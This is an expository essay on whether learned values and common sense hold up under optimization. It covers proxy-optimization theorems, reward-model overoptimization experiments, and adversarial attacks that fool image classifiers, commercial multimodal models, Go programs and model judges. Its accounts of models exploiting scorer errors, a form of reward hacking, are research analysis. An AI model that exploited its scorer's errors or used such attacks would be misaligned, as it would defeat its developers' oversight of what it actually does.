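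Both theorems make the strong assumption of independence, which the researchers think real scorers violate. In their example, the scorer makes errors only about middling options, those with true values between −1 and 1. The errors are normally distributed, so they have light tails, and they average zero. An extremely high score is still much more likely to come from a large error about a middling option than from an option that is really that good, so the average true value of the selected options never gets far past 1. Human ratings could easily have this pattern, with people agreeing almost unanimously about kindness and cruelty but disagreeing widely about everything in between.

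These proofs don't refer to goodness, so they apply equally to a commonsense model that rates plausibility. They imply a difference between values and common sense only if the two kinds of scorer have different errors, or if people search harder with one than with the other.

### Leaving something out, and leaving nothing out

An older worry is that a proxy might leave out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with a person and a robot. The state of the world has L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

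Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers can measure only revenue and engagement, the system moves everything into those two and ends with about 7.1 of each, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

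In this example the loss is limited because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. The general theorem gives two conditions for an unlimited loss. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute matters less and less compared with what must be given up for it. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any given level of utility, fully optimizing the incomplete objective leaves utility below it. This is true whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses, because the robot can always give up a little more of an omitted attribute to gain a little more of an included one.

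The theorem explains the burning building example well, because the user's formula included distance and omitted survival. It fits learned values less well, because it applies only to objectives that give some attribute no weight at all. Grace argued, using the example of faces, that a system trained on a lot of data is unlikely to leave out the nose.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examines what can go wrong even when an AI's values leave out nothing that humans value. In its model, researchers cannot check that the AI's values equal human values, but they can require the two to pass some test of similarity. The AI then optimizes its learned value function without limit. The function counts as catastrophic if this drives human value to its lowest possible level from every starting point and under every method of optimization. This strict definition excludes functions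 that lead to disaster under only some methods.

One of the tests limits the share of outcomes on which the AI and the researchers disagree. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. An AI that agrees exactly about the first three but rates the collision at 1.0 disagrees about only one setting, yet with enough optimization it will always choose the collision. Whether such a test can exclude every catastrophic function depends on how many outcomes people regard as perfect. The more there are, the more disagreement the researchers can allow.

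If outcomes vary continuously, a test on sampled outcomes never excludes every harmful value function. It only limits the probability that the AI's value function differs noticeably from the human one on a sampled outcome, so a function that matches the human one except for a very thin spike at the worst outcome can still pass. A third test requires the AI to value every attribute that people value, always preferring more of each. The AI may still trade them off at the wrong rate. A restaurant manager who wants to serve more meals and satisfy more customers could end up serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody. In general, the AI can settle on any outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, including the one people like least.

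These results show that bad value functions can pass the tests, but not how often training would produce one. The spike is artificial, and a network trained on millions of human judgments might never contain anything like it. The wrong trade-off is much more plausible, because people often disagree about trade-offs and the training data may include few cases where one valued thing goes to an extreme at the expense of another. The 2ε bound would exclude the worst functions if someone could check it across every possible outcome.

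### The first measured curves

Whether real scorers turn down under pressure is an empirical matter, and researchers need a measure of pressure to study it. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let Q(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) the probability after optimization. Then

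KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimized model concentrates on answers that the original rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. When the Outcome Pump shifts a coin from even odds to 99 to 1, the divergence is about 0.64 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws.

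*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of these effects. Human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and used the gold model to measure the quality of the resulting answers.

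The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, in which the model itself is trained by trial and error to score well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

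The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and between proxies. Roughly, α is the early rate of gain and β is the strength of the decline. The fitted gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n applies weak optimization pressure. If the gain peaked at 1,000 draws, the formula predicts that it would return to zero only after about 50 billion. Nobody has tested the formula that far, but Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

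Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. This is mildly encouraging, because a more capable model might have exploited the proxy sooner.

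Independent normal noise would have let the gold score keep rising indefinitely, so it cannot explain the decline. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. Models have since become far stronger. The gold scorer was also only a stand-in for real human preferences, and the experiment did not measure any errors it made about them, so the measured decline covers only part of the problem.

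The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

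### Whether a KL penalty helps

Developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model during training, to keep the model near the answers on which the scorer is reliable. In the OpenAI experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if scores have heavy tails. A model could give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer that the scorer wildly overrates. Such answers are not extremely rare in the original model, so making them slightly more common adds very little divergence. The researchers prove that a model can reach any average score, however high, while staying as close to the original as one likes. If the true values have light tails, such a model may be no better than the original.

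They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with one of them. They also searched automatically for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best string from the search was so improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 strings.

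If reward models have light tails, the decline at OpenAI must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality are not independent, so that answers with large errors in their favour also tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### More data and larger scorers

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with much larger models, using a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

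The peak rose very slowly with more data, closely following the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. Because the first two fit almost equally well, the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

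The researchers also derive the square root from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of quality and K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Each half of the bound has an intuitive reason. A search that moves only K nats from the original model cannot concentrate on anything rarer than K nats allow. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can at best identify the finest of those, and the best of N normal draws improves only with the square root of log N.

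On this account, more data allows more useful search, since K can grow in step with log M, but each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Moving 50 nats from the original model would require roughly 5 × 10^21 comparisons, far more than people could ever supply.

That figure is probably much too pessimistic about values, because the model assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to the quality of another. Human judgments have a great deal of structure. Someone who has learned that it is wrong to trick one pensioner does not need a separate comparison to learn that it is wrong to trick another. The same structure let language models pick up common sense from a finite amount of text. In the experiments, too, the proxies had to generalize to requests that were not in their training data, and the growth was still slow. Those proxies were all small language models,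 and a much larger one may have learned far more about people from text before it is trained on any comparisons, and so may generalize better from them.

These results also do not establish that enough data would eliminate the decline. In the theoretical model, an ideal scorer's curve flattens out, and extra search does no harm. The measured peak is the best result at any number of draws, so it does not show whether the gold score was falling by the end. Aouad and colleagues mention that cautious scoring and combining several reward models can reduce overoptimization. They also describe a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimizing for outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability when the agent has a very large range of outcomes to choose from. Larger scorers and more data have so far moved and raised the peak, but nobody has demonstrated that either removes it.

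### Proxies that survive optimization

Some proxies remain useful under very strong optimization. Programs trained to maximize the score in the Atari game Breakout become superb players. The score is an imperfect measure of skill, because the farther bricks are worth more points and a program may aim for those first when a person would rather finish the round quickly. But the program can only move a paddle from side to side, and it can't earn a high score that way without playing well. In a boat-racing game, by contrast, an OpenAI program learned to score highly without completing the course.

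Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two changes to their model that prevent the loss. In the first, the robot leaves every attribute that its objective omits exactly as it was, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. However, someone would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, the person keeps revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. Combining the two changes leads to the best possible state. If the robot can waste resources, the guarantee disappears, and in the worst case the person's best option is to switch it off immediately.

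A scorer can also correct for its own errors. In the heavy-tailed example, options with a raw score of 10 had an average true value of 0.4. A scorer with an accurate model of its error distribution would report 0.4, and a search for the highest corrected score would select options with raw scores between 3 and 4. Aouad and colleagues use such a scorer in their proofs, which reports the expected quality of each answer given all the comparisons. On average, the option it selects is exactly as good as reported, so further search cannot make the expected result worse. However, the scorer's model of its errors must be correct, even for options unlike any in its data. People make a similar correction when they distrust an investment because its promised returns are too high.

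In all these cases, the highest-scoring option within reach is actually good. The rules of the game ensure this in Breakout, and in the other cases a restriction on the robot, a person who keeps correcting it, or a scorer that discounts implausibly high ratings does. None of these cases requires a scorer that is accurate everywhere. A proxy that was safe without such help would have to meet a far stricter standard. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that if raising the proxy must never lower the true reward, whatever the machine does, then the proxy must rank every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward does, except in trivial cases.

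## Whether common sense survives the same pressure

Language models have passed tests of common sense, but none of those tests involved searching for the answer a model would rate highest. Researchers have run such searches on models of language, vision and games, usually to improve the models or test their security. The results give a rough idea of how well common sense would hold up if an AI optimized for it.

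### The most probable translation is often blank

A translation program contains a learned scorer, and people can easily judge its translations. Given an English sentence, the program assigns a probability to every possible German sentence, one word piece at a time. A high probability usually indicates a good translation, so the obvious policy is to output the most probable sentence. But there are too many sentences to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, the possible translations of up to 20 pieces outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore approximate this policy with *beam search*, which extends several promising translations at once and drops the weaker ones at each step.

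Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, worked out how to find the translation that a model scores highest. Each added piece lowers a translation's probability, so once an unfinished translation is less probable than some finished one, none of its continuations can score highest and the search can skip them all. They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences, and the highest-scoring German translation was blank for 51.8 percent of them.

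| Search method | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Blank translations | Quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest piece each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The program was useful only because its usual search, beam search, failed to find the translations it rated highest. A larger and better model still rated a blank translation highest for 25.8 percent of the sentences. When the researchers ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the original, many of the new top-rated translations were only slightly longer than that minimum. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search, which always finds the top-rated translation, did a little better than beam search.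 The scorer ranked translations of the right length well, and its serious errors were about length.

This fault seldom appears in ordinary use, because even the most probable output can be very rare. Suppose a model gives the blank translation a probability of 0.1 percent and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 good translations. Each good one then has a probability of about 0.01 percent, a tenth that of the blank one. But a translation drawn at random from the model will be good 999 times in 1,000. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about long texts. If the most likely choice at each of 100 steps has a probability of 80 percent, the most probable sequence makes that choice every time, but it comes up only about once in five billion draws.

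Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, checked this by drawing 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. At least one blank appeared for 3 to 33 percent of the sentences, depending on the languages and the kind of text. For those sentences, only about one draw in 1,000 was blank. Eikema and Aziz attribute the problem more to searching for the most probable output than to the model itself. They also tried drawing 30 translations and picking the one most similar, on average, to the others. A blank resembles none of the others, so this method doesn't choose it. On average, the method beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, but did somewhat worse for German.

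General-purpose language models have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel used an exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 requests from LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. That response was blank for 70.7 percent of the requests. The figures were 16 and 7.7 percent for two versions trained further on complete responses. Better training evidently helps, but Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of its training data could have a terrible most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, and the data occasionally contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output once more than about 8 in 10^30 texts are bad.

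They also describe a case where searching helps. If a collection of 100-word stories has a random spelling mistake in every tenth word, a typical sample from a perfect model will contain about ten mistakes, while the most probable story will contain none. Search removes varied errors, because each one is rare, and selects repetitive ones. A scorer for values could make either kind of error.

The fault in these results is the use of probability as a measure of quality. Probability is a decent proxy for quality among typical texts but can be useless for the most probable ones, as the objection predicts for learned values. The models may still have learned what a translation is. A model that has correctly learned how often each text occurs may be right to rank a blank first, and most current models would reject a blank page if asked whether it was a good translation. The largest of these models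 is small by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Hardened image classifiers

Image classifiers are the classic target of *adversarial search*, a search for inputs that a model gets wrong. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could change a classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. The main defence has been *adversarial training*, in which developers create such pictures during training and teach the classifier the right answers to them.

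This defence partly works. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four strong classifiers trained this way. The best of them identified 79.7 percent of ordinary test images, and 62.3 percent when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

Reznik and colleagues then ran a wider search. They took two of the classifiers at a time and looked for images that the two would confidently label differently, such as a lion and a container ship. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator rather than the pixels, so that the results would still look like pictures of something. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86 percent of the time and matched each classifier's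 label about half the time.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers kept only images on which the two classifiers disagreed. Whichever label a person chose, exactly one classifier matched it, so the average had to be about 50 percent. A fairer test used 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with people on 67.3 percent of judgments, while people agreed with one another on 81.3 percent. The search had therefore found images that many classifiers misclassified but most people did not.

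The experiment also bears on the reply about faces, that a model of typical cases could keep a search away from anything the scorer misjudges. The search used only images from a generator trained on real photographs, and it still found images the scorer misjudged. However, it could make the generator blend two categories, a combination that is rare in real photographs. A stricter limit might have worked better, but it would also have ruled out more of the unusual images.

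Commercial models that read both text and images are also vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that altered images misled five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and models from the GPT-5.6 family, 66.7 percent of the time on average. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Telling a panda from a dog is basic everyday knowledge, and these models get it right in almost any ordinary picture.

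### Go programs that lose to weak players

Image classifiers also make plenty of ordinary mistakes, so a lack of skill could explain these failures. That explanation doesn't work for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, and the rules settle who has won.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) nevertheless describes a program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The trained program beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, although it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It steers the game towards positions where KataGo's stones form a ring, and KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the strategy without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

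*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun to use, was to include hand-built examples of the ring in the program's training. The second was to put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the program then trained against it. The third was to build a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table gives the attackers' win rates. A program plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64.

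| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-built examples (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| More hand-built examples (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence nearly always stopped the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks became harder to find. The new attacker that won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round program won only 4 percent when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker with less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. A person who understands one version can easily deal with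 the others, but the programs had not learned the general rule even after seeing many examples.

These contests date from 2022 to 2024, and later programs may do better. Even so, Go should have been an easy case for a defender. An attacker can make only legal moves, nobody disputes who won, and the program's average play was already superhuman. None of the failures happened because the subject was vague or complex.

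### Everyday questions with a catch

Language models can also fail at common sense in the narrow sense. In early 2026, many of them recommended walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the short distance, which draws attention away from this unstated requirement.

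The models had the relevant knowledge. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question 20 times in each of six ways. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It was right 85 percent of the time when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, and every time when also given further details. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with these instructions alone, but in only 0 to 30 percent of trials when they were part of a longer set. These are small experiments on a single question, but they suggest that whether a model applies what it knows can depend heavily on the wording around the question.

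Broader tests gave similar results. *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used questions that combined several everyday facts and also asked about each fact separately. When GPT-4o answered a combined question correctly, it also got all the separate facts right only about half the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. GPT-4o is now an old model. In *BrainBench* (2026), the models tested averaged 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical constraint, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73 percent.

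Rewording causes similar problems in related subjects. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the order of the premises in a logic problem made little difference to GPT-5, but fully rewriting them lowered its score by a further 11 percentage points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a much larger drop on news questions that the researchers rewrote to mislead. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did almost equally well on the ordinary questions, at 88 and 96 percent, but on the misleading ones GPT-5 fell to 19 percent, close to guessing among six options, and Grok 4 fell to 70 percent.

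But models are improving quickly on trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading language. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 41.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4 percent by November 2025, and Claude Fable 81.9 percent by June 2026. The human average is 83.7 percent, but it comes from only nine people, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls it provisional. A summary on the website Tabbit lists the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, which would be above the human average.

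Two other findings favour the models. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering had average accuracies of between 86 and 99 percent while someone kept challenging their answers. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison had overestimated people, who make many of the same mistakes as weaker models.

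On this evidence, the common sense of the best current models holds up fairly well under mild pressure. But a fixed list of trick questions is a weak search for failures. The people who wrote the questions didn't test millions of variations on the model, whereas the Go attackers played game after game against the program they were trying to beat. A model that matches people on SimpleBench might still fail if someone searched as hard for everyday questions it gets wrong.

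### Reward models and model judges

Scorers trained on human preferences fail in similar ways, even without the heavier selection that Gao and colleagues studied. Some reward models change their ranking of two answers when someone rewords the answers without changing their meaning. Some *model judges*, which are language models that grade other models' answers, gave good marks to answers with no relevant content, much as the translation program gave its highest score to a blank. Many of these judges were supposed to assess correctness rather than goodness, so their failures are evidence against the reliability of learned judgment in general, not only of learned values.

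Adversarial training helps here too. Developers can collect answers that a scorer overrates, label them as bad and retrain the scorer on them, or they can train a second model to find such answers. This can largely remove a judge's vulnerability to a particular trick and let a reward model withstand more optimization before the results get worse. As in Go, resisting the tricks used in training is only weak evidence that the scorer will resist new ones. A developer would need to test the retrained scorer against an attacker trained specifically against it.

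### What difference is left

Models of translation, vision and Go all fail under a strong enough search, so such failures are not unique to values. Translation models fail this way even though cultures do not disagree about whether a blank page is a good translation. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that learned common sense is robust and learned values are fragile because of their subject. It is more plausible as a claim about how people use the two. People mostly ask a model for common sense about ordinary situations, while in Barnett's proposal a learned judgment of outcomes could become the target of a general-purpose maximizer.

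This leaves much of the commonsense update intact, because models still apply both common sense and knowledge of human values well in ordinary cases. But the success of common sense cannot be evidence that learned values would survive strong optimization, because no one has shown that common sense would survive it either.

People resist many of these attacks, so a defender of the update could answer that sturdier knowledge must be possible. Amateur Go players cope with the ring, and most people agreed about the images that confused the classifiers. This is good reason to think that models could do better than they do now, but it is weaker evidence that people would withstand the same search. Nobody can play millions of games against a person whose memory resets after each one, and a person who loses to a trick once will watch for it the next time. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs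 a similar advantage by letting them update while an attacker is still learning to beat them.

Another difference is that a picture of a panda causes trouble only if someone alters it, so a developer can avoid many failures by keeping attackers out. But if a system chooses its plans by searching for whatever its learned values rate highest, that search can exploit errors in those values without any attacker.

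Repairs may also be harder for values. Stahlberg and Byrne could constrain the length of a translation because they could see that the highest-scoring ones were too short, and KataGo's developer could add examples of the ring because the program had visibly lost. In both cases, someone could recognise the failure without relying on the scorer. That is often possible for values too, but when a plan is unfamiliar or thoughtful people disagree about it, it is much less clear what would provide an independent check, as the final score does in Go.

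None of these experiments compares common sense and values under equal pressure. Their percentages can't be compared directly because they count different things, such as blank outputs, lost games and misread pictures. A matched test would train two scorers of the same size on the same number of human comparisons. Raters would choose the more plausible of two accounts of an everyday event to train one scorer, and the answer that describes the kinder way to act to train the other. The experimenters would then run best-of-n sampling with each scorer, using the same language model and the same values of n, and give new raters plenty of time to check how good the winning answers were.

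If true quality peaked at about the same n for both scorers, it would seem to matter little whether they judged kindness or plausibility. If it peaked sooner for kindness, that might still be because people disagree more about kindness, which makes the training labels noisier. The experimenters could test this by adding random errors to the plausibility labels until both sets of labels had the same rate of agreement. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence that values are harder to optimize safely than common sense.

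## What settles the answer in extreme and disputed cases

Two people who disagree about a position in Go can play it out and count the score. Similarly, anyone who doubts a common-sense claim about how things fall can drop something and watch. Such experiments are most useful in unusual cases, where common sense about physics is often badly wrong.

### Everyday physics at its limits

If a passenger walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, the commonsense answer for the passenger's speed over the ground is 105 km/h. According to special relativity, speeds u and v combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. On a train the difference is far too small to notice. But if a spacecraft moving at 75 percent of the speed of light fires a probe forwards at 75 percent relative to the spacecraft, the commonsense answer is 150 percent and the right answer is 96 percent.

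Very small things are just as strange. Suppose someone fires electrons at a barrier with two slits and records where they land on a screen behind it. Electrons reach some spots when one slit is open but almost never when both are, even though it seems obvious that opening the second slit can only increase the number landing at any spot.

A model could therefore learn everything people take for granted about the physical world and still be wrong about extreme cases. Common sense is no more reliable than values in such cases, but physicists have found out what to replace it with. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners and compared them with clocks on the ground. Common sense predicts that the clocks will stay in step. Those that flew east came back about 59 nanoseconds behind, and those that flew west about 273 nanoseconds ahead, roughly as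 relativity predicts. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the experiment, and their beliefs won't affect the readings.

Nobody knows of a similar experiment that would show whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical digital copies of a person.

### What corrects a belief and what corrects a value

Yudkowsky relies on this difference in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that when a system has a false belief, reality "hits back" at its wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a mistaken utility function, which is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Such a function can fit every case in training and still go wrong on a wider range of cases, without any observation contradicting it.

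Suppose an AI designs bridges. If it overestimates the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down, whether it is trying to save lives or money. If it gives too little weight to the sleep of people who live nearby, the bridges will stand and traffic will flow, and only someone who already cares about the residents' sleep will notice the mistake.

Correcting one belief can also help correct others. A habit of reasoning that leads to errors in chemistry will probably lead to errors in economics too, so fixing it improves both. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument say that values aren't connected in this way, and that having half of human values would not lead a system to acquire the other half.

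Critics reply that human feedback corrects a model's values the way experiments correct beliefs, because developers choose what training penalizes. If half of a model's training examples concern how to treat people, training penalizes a cruel answer as much as a false one. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie can next learn that it may lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

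This is a good reply for cases that people can check. Yudkowsky objects that human feedback is not reliable ground truth, because a model also learns the raters' systematic errors, as in his thumbs-up thought experiment. If nearly all raters underestimate how much noise disturbs sleep, the model will too. An engineer with a poor theory of steel also makes systematic errors, but they don't change how the steel in the bridge behaves.

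The contrast between beliefs and values is less sharp for a learned scorer than for a utility function, because what people approve of is itself a fact about the world. A model that expects people to welcome a motorway beside their bedrooms will mispredict what they write about motorways, and training on text will correct it. Language models learned much of what they know about values this way. Training also corrects their mistakes about people's opinions on strange cases, if people have discussed those cases. It doesn't correct the model where people have no opinion yet, or where their opinion is itself mistaken.

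People who have to live with a decision can also complain about it, which has exposed many moral errors. But complaints take time, and the people harmed must be able to make themselves heard. Complaints would not help with a plan whose victims are all dead, or one that leaves everybody content because it has changed what they want.

### Whether reasoners would agree about ethics

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) in a personal capacity, observes there that philosophers spend much of their time on what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. They take a concept that people apply confidently to familiar cases, such as knowledge or right action, and work out how it applies to unfamiliar ones. When a general principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, they revise one or the other until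 the two fit together.

Carlsmith thinks all rational beings might converge on similar practices in science and mathematics, but he suspects ethics depends much more on the contingencies of human psychology. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values may disagree about this, and so may people who start from the same values but extend them to pigs in different ways. There may be no objectively correct way to extend them, but people might still care a great deal that an AI does it their way. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching physics.

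Moral realists can reject this contrast. They believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and many expect careful reasoners to converge on those truths. Mathematics is an encouraging precedent, because mathematicians can't run experiments on infinite sets but still reach agreement about them by checking one another's proofs. If ethics is similar, a sufficiently capable AI might find the right answer to an extreme case that no human rater has considered.

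Carlsmith allows that this is possible, but the record so far is not very encouraging. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but respondents were divided fairly evenly among the main families of ethical theory. Even if realism is true, developers may have no accepted way to check an AI's answer. The AI might also reach a true conclusion that its developers found appalling, which they would have trouble telling apart from a fault in its training.

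### Whether good judgment carries over to new cases

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) raises the related but more general worry that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations in which its alignment does not. Yudkowsky explains this partly by saying that intelligence has a relatively simple core that works almost everywhere and alignment does not.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the reverse. His subject is the ability to judge outcomes, which he thinks is easier than the ability to bring them about and so should hold up better in new situations. He gives five reasons:

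- Developers can often build a reward model by adding a small, simple component to a large language model, and language models already judge everyday ethical questions about as well as people do.
- A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, whereas an agent that is unsure how to reach a goal has to explore.
- Checking is usually easier than producing. It is much easier to verify a proof than to find one.
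- People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and seldom from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
- Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can bring it about.

For these reasons, a capable AI will probably have a good idea of what people value in most situations, including many new ones, but some of the reasons are weaker for extreme or disputed cases. The reward model can be small because it uses concepts the language model has already learned, so its size is little evidence of how many cases those concepts cover. A proof is easy to check because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but people have no such agreement about whether an unfamiliar future would be good. Children know whether they want a sweet, but they have no settled view on how many people should exist.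 Many people in the past also sincerely thought slavery was good, so confident misjudgment is more common than Millidge suggests.

Caution is the most useful of the five, but a cautious judge, like the self-correcting scorers described earlier, has to identify where it is likely to be wrong. It also needs a safe option to fall back on, and some cases don't have one. A hospital with one kidney and two patients, for example, has to make a choice that some people will think is wrong.

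Millidge accepts part of the objection. He says a reward model might have "adversarial modes", meaning inputs it scores very inaccurately, and that a system optimizing directly against it without restraint could find them. His claim is therefore about how well judgment generalizes to new situations that nobody has selected for high scores.

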